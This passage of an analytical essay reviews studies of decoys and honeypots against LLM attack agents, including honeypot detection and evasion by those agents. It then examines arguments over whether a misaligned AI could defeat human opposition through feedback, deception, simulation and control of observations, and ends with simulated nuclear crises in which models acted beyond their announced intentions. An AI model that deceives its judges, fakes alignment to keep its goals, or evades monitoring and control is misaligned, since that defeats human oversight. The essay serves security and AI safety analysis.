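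The attacker stole the records in 20 of 20 runs with the weakness open, 0 of 20 with it closed, and 0 of 20 with a fake key in its place. The fake key prevented no more thefts than closing the weakness did, but it also identified and blocked the attacker in 19 of its 20 runs, which closing the weakness alone could not do.

This test is better designed than the others, but it couldn't have shown a preventive benefit from the decoy, because the repair had already reduced the successes to zero. The model was also tiny by current standards, with 4 billion parameters, and it faced only one synthetic target. Even with no successes in 20 runs, the true success rate could be as high as 16%.

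In an exploratory run, Ghifiardi also found that a decoy can catch a legitimate AI agent. The agent already had a valid key, but it found the fake one, used it instead and lost its access. Defenders' usual assumption that honest users never touch a decoy is less safe when those users are AI agents that explore, so a block should be easy to reverse.

### Sending the attacker to a copy

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) studied how to defend web applications against flaws that the defender doesn't know about and so can't fix. An AI model read each application's source code, predicted where attacks might come and planned decoys, without being told about the real flaw. When a visitor touched a decoy or attacked one of the predicted places, a router sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

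The researchers tested two attackers. One ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the other was ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions.

| Study | Attacker | Successes without the defence | Successes with it | Real weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 10 | 0 of 30 | Left open |
| Wang, Yu and Sun | Eight tools, two models each | 46 of 48 | 38 of 48 | Left open |
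| Ghifiardi | Small local model | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Closed |
| Roh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | Open until detection |
| Roh and colleagues | ARTEX | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 (31 valid runs) | Open until detection |
| Roh and colleagues | ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Open until detection |

In 26 of these 60 tasks, ARTEX's attack succeeded on the copy while the real application stayed intact. The attacker's feedback correctly showed that the attack had worked, and the attacker was wrong only about which machine it was on. Better feedback about the attack itself would not have corrected that mistake.

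How much the decoys contributed is less clear. In 28 of the 51 valid runs with ARTEX, the attacker revealed itself by attacking a place the defender had predicted. It touched a decoy in only 23. A system that simply blocked every visitor it detected might have protected the real application just as well, but Roh and colleagues did not test one. Diversion probably has one advantage over blocking, because a diverted attacker may think it has won instead of realizing it was detected and coming back under another identity.

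The test made detection easier than it would be in practice, because the attacker couldn't change its identity. Each task also had only one run per condition. The defence depends on detecting the attacker early, and ARTEX usually revealed itself within about six requests. An attacker that went straight to the real flaw might succeed before being detected. The defender's predictions included the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 cases, so the defence often relied on the attacker exploring first.

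Other attackers have explored less. In one of Ghifiardi's early runs, a somewhat larger model found a real key, ignored every decoy and obtained the records after six requests. Singer and colleagues found that layered decoys delayed a scripted attacker by 49% when it had to explore the network, but by only about 2.5% when it already knew the layout.

### Attackers that suspect a trap

Holding an attacker's attention is harder for a decoy than detecting the attacker. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of fixed decoy on six language models. On average, the decoys influenced less than a fifth of the agent's behaviour over 20 steps. The researchers then built a system that invents new files and records as the attacker explores, and keeps them consistent with what the attacker has already seen.

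They tested the system with four attacker models on 15 web applications. None of the 60 pairings of model and application produced a successful attack on the real target in three attempts, and nearly 90% of the attackers' claims of success rested on evidence from the decoy. Some of these attackers might have failed anyway, but the difficulty of the tasks probably doesn't explain all 60 failures. The applications came from the same collection as Roh's 40 tasks, where attacks on undefended targets succeeded at least half the time.

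Attackers can also learn to look for decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) mentions attack agents that skip any machine they suspect of being a honeypot. Roh and colleagues cite a study in which suitable instructions made agents good at spotting honeypots.

An agent that spots one decoy can still report another as genuine. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, and in five of those reports it had labelled something else a decoy. In one of the five, it worked out from a failed login that a leaked password was fake, but still reported a planted key from the same file as real. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

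If an attacker avoids suspected decoys, the defender can also make a real server look like a decoy, and the attacker may leave it alone.

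## Judging claims that an AI system could correct its way past human opposition

Each attack agent in the tests with decoys had one target, and people lost little if it succeeded. Some researchers worry about a far more capable AI system that pursues its own goals for months or years while people try to stop it. One reason to expect such a system to win is that it would learn from every setback. This argument depends on a theory of how minds become competent and an assumption about what people would let the system observe.

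### Why competence might spread when values do not

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that an AI system's capabilities will carry over to new subjects more readily than its alignment, meaning its pursuit of the goals its makers intended. He thinks many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so a system that learns enough of these lessons becomes generally competent. He calls the system's goals a "free parameter" because the lessons don't determine them.

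Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal as long as the system behaves well in training. *Why would we expect the first thing to be so hard*, a forum comment, gives the example of an AI that developers train to make as much diamond as possible, but that ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi and believes that making diamond will help. It makes diamond as eagerly as an AI that wanted diamond, so its rewards don't reveal the difference.

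The main evidence is an analogy with human evolution. People reached the Moon and invented contraception, although natural selection rewarded them for leaving descendants and never for building rockets. The analogy rests on a single case, and a commenter under Soares's post objects that it can't settle much until someone works out how evolution differs from building an AI. The commenter also asks whether raising a child counts as a second case. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, describes the opposite view, that alignment carries over further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI.

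Even if Soares is right about competence, competence helps an AI against people only if its feedback stays informative when they resist. Feedback from physical experiments meets this condition. An engineer whose model bridge collapses learns something true about loads, and studying steel doesn't change how it behaves. But an investigator who knows that an AI is studying him can change his behavior or let it see only what he wants it to see. The AI may have learned to reason well, and even to spot lies, in settings where nobody opposed it, but it can't have learned there whether this investigator is reading its messages.

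Yudkowsky doesn't assume that an AI could keep trying until it succeeded. As an example of the scale of task he has in mind, he imagines an AI destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He says nobody gets a thousand failed tries at that, because people would notice. An AI that succeeded would have to get the skill from elsewhere. Evidence that opponents can spoil feedback therefore weakens the claim that an AI would win by trial and error, but does less to weaken the claim that it would need hardly any trials. Anyone who makes the second claim has to explain how the AI learned enough about its opponents beforehand.

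### Barak and Edelman on long-range strategy

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), doubt that extra intelligence helps much with long-range strategy. They draw a comparison with weather forecasting, where a sophisticated model easily beats a simple one over a few days but loses its advantage as the forecast gets longer. They expect the same with companies and countries, whose future depends on many people who are hard to predict. On this view, AI would outperform human engineers by more than it would outperform human chief executives. They add that an AI with long-term goals would face people who have AI tools of their own.

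Long tasks are also hard to learn. Suppose an agent is rewarded only after H steps, and each step has a probability ε of leading to a dead end. It gets a useful signal with probability

(1 − ε)ᴴ.

If each step has an independent 2% chance of error (ε), the chance of finishing without an error is 82% for ten steps, 13% for a hundred and about one in 24,000 for five hundred. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which isn't possible in an election.

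Barak and Edelman's data on leadership are less convincing. In Swedish army entrance tests, men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors scored 1.2. Barak and Edelman infer that leadership depends less on this kind of ability. But men who ran companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 above average and earned about a third as much as those who ran the largest. Differences among people also can't reveal much about a mind far outside the human range.

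A commenter on their blog replies that an AI would need to find only one long-range strategy that worked. According to a reply on the Alignment Forum, they address one way of losing control and neglect two others. In one of the neglected cases, an AI with long-term goals does well in training so that its developers won't change those goals. This explains how a dangerous goal could survive training, but it doesn't show whether the AI could then defeat people who opposed it.

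The objection also depends on the AI getting quick, accurate feedback. A sailor crossing an ocean doesn't need a forecast for the twentieth day if she can check the sky every morning and adjust her sails. An agent with such feedback can likewise break a long task into short ones, which is where Barak and Edelman expect AI to do best. If opponents take the feedback away, the agent has to plan further ahead, where Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to help least. Their argument is therefore much stronger when people can interfere with what the AI observes.

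Both sides' forecasts can now be checked against four years of evidence. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the use of reinforcement learning for mathematics, code and a growing range of other tasks. But answers in mathematics and code can often be checked quickly, so this success fits Barak and Edelman's distinction between short tasks and long strategies.

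Yudkowsky thought fast capability gains were likely. According to the 2026 reassessment, as quoted in another comment, no sharp jump had come yet, even though developers were already using AI heavily in AI research. The commenter isn't surprised, because people still have to take part in that research. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that even fully automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence.

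### Planning time and waiting time

Claims about fast AI often treat lag as a single quantity. It helps to divide it into P, the time the agent spends planning and deciding, and W, the time it waits for the result. If a faster computer cuts planning time by a factor of k, the lag becomes

P/k + W.

However large k is, the agent can't complete its cycle more than (P + W)/W times as fast. The table uses invented figures to show the effect of planning a thousand times faster.

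| Task | Planning | Waiting | New lag | Cycle speeds up by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a program | 50 minutes | 10 minutes | About 10 minutes | 6 times |
| Building a factory | 4 weeks | 20 weeks | About 20 weeks | 1.2 times |
| Winning an election | 6 months | 42 months | About 42 months | 1.14 times |

While builders work on the factory, the faster agent could still prepare responses to thousands of possible faults, so each correction might be better even if corrections came hardly any more often. It could also build several factories at once, which would give it parallel trials that it can't get from a single election.

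People can sometimes make an AI wait longer for results. A regulator can postpone a decision, and a rival can decline to reply, though the delay may hurt them too. When results arrive quickly, people have too little time to plan. A committee that meets once a week can't review every step of an AI that gets a result every hour, so the committee has to set limits in advance, like the spending cap for the agent that bought spare parts.

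Simulation can replace some of the waiting. A commenter under Soares's post points out that an AI with a model of the world could test a plan in any scenario, limited only by computing power. It might test a plan on a million simulated regulators in an afternoon, but the results would reflect what it already believed about regulators. The Stratego programs could rely on their simulators because the game's rules were known exactly.

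### Who controls the observations

An AI system may be faster than the people opposing it, run many copies of itself and deceive them skilfully. The people may control its sensors, the records it reads and physical access to its computers. Either side may lack some of these advantages. For example, if the people let the same AI keep their records, they have given up one of their main advantages.

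Running many copies gives the AI more attempts, but copies that rely on the same forged record may all fail. Each failed attempt can also warn the people opposing the AI.

An agent that doubts its observations can look for better ones, but doing so may expose it. Suppose it must choose between two suppliers, one of which secretly works for its opponent. Each inquiry points to the right supplier 80% of the time, and the agent chooses the supplier that most inquiries point to. An inquiry may also alert the opponent, who then stops the project.

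| Inquiries | Chance of choosing correctly | Success if each inquiry has a 10% chance of alerting the opponent | Success if that chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 79% |
| 3 | 90% | 65% | 87% |
| 7 | 97% | 46% | 90% |

With a 10% chance of discovery, the agent does best to ask once and accept that it will be wrong one time in five. People who watch it closely can therefore limit what it learns without forging anything. Questions also show what the asker doesn't know. When the Germans asked Garbo where the V-1s were landing, they told MI5 what they needed to know.

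The people correcting an AI have the same difficulty, because they rely on observing what it does, and Yudkowsky points out that a system can earn approval by deceiving the people who judge it. They also make predictable errors, which a system can learn to exploit. Approval is therefore poor evidence about an AI that is trying to win it, unless the judges can check the results in a way the AI can't influence. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, criticises a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's later book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His approach to safety relies on controlling an AI's options as well as its motivations, and limits on its options could still protect people who had misjudged its motivations.

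### Military arguments about faster decisions

A version of the claim that faster computing wins also appears in military writing. JAPCC's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* reports that some theorists expect AI to make lethal battlefield decisions far faster than people can. Boyd's critics had already objected to equating speed with advantage, and several writers on military AI add that automation gives an enemy more to attack.

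In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, James Johnson (2022) argues that AI can't reliably replace or even complement people in understanding a strategic situation. He thinks growing reliance on AI will make human involvement more important. In a shorter version, he warns that the line between a machine's predictions and human judgment will blur. For example, an officer who receives three options from a machine has already let it rule out the others.

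Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay reached a similar conclusion in *Prediction and Judgment* the same year. They argue that AI makes prediction easier, which raises the value of good data and of judgment about what matters. An enemy therefore has more reason to attack both. Edward Geist, in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), doubts that AI will make war transparent, because it can also help a state deceive enemy sensors and analysts.

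These are arguments, not experimental results. Johnson's weakest claim is that machines can't perform "intrinsically human traits" such as moral leadership, since he offers no test a machine could pass or fail. The point about data is stronger because it doesn't depend on machines staying limited. Even a brilliant analyst can be misled by forged reports, though she may be more likely to notice the forgery.

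### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments can at least show how current models respond to an opponent. *AI Arms and Influence* (Kenneth Payne, 2026) reports 21 simulated crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Each then saw what the other had done. Payne rated the actions on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

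In games without a deadline, the models' forecasts were off by an average of 85 to 149 points, which Payne considers fairly accurate. The forecasts failed badly when an opponent changed its behaviour. In one game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns. On the last turn before the deadline, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. Gemini's observations had all been true, but they came from a period when GPT-5.2 had less reason to attack.

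The models didn't always learn from true feedback, even when an opponent's habits stayed the same. At low levels of conflict, Claude usually did what it announced, but at the middle level it went further than announced 70% of the time. Payne reports that Claude's opponents failed to adapt, although the pattern was visible in the record they kept of its moves. This is direct evidence against assuming that an agent will learn everything it could from its observations. Stronger models have appeared since and may learn better.

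Payne also made some actions escalate by accident, to imitate the fog of war. Only the model that had the accident knew it was one, so its opponent saw the real action but could easily misjudge the motive. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from one. Some models then tried to exploit the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given them.

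The sample is small. In games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance of all six wins falling in the deadline games. But the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the two. He also gave the leaders personalities, including one he described as unpredictable, which may explain some of the erratic play.

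In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) traded realism for a much larger sample. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked eight models to choose from a fixed list of actions. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses. On questions about escalation, models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

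Copies of a model may therefore disagree about what to do, which weakens the assumption that they would act together. This inconsistency isn't a mixed strategy, because nobody chose the probabilities to suit the opponent. Some of the inconsistency comes from the test, since Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options and used a setting that makes a model's answers vary. Copies that could exchange messages might also resolve their disagreements.

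Every model in the benchmark chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on escalation, while each of Payne's models used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 64–86% of its games. Repetition explains part of the gap. A 2% chance on each of 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, gives a 28% chance of nuclear use at least once in a game. The rest probably comes from differences between the models and the pressure of a contest that one side has to lose. A model's answers to single questions are therefore a poor guide to what it would do over a long conflict.

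Neither study set models against people. Payne cites an earlier study that compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models were more aggressive than the experts and didn't respond meaningfully to differences between opponents, but they weren't playing against the experts. The benchmark offered no option to ask for more information, and Payne's players couldn't hide or forge a past action. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether an AI could overcome human opposition by correcting its mistakes when those people control what it sees.

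A direct test would pit a model against a team that controls some of its observations, then compare the result with a contest in which the team leaves those observations alone. A contest over a factory or an election would take months or years, so researchers would probably run short contests, the kind Barak and Edelman already expect AI to win.
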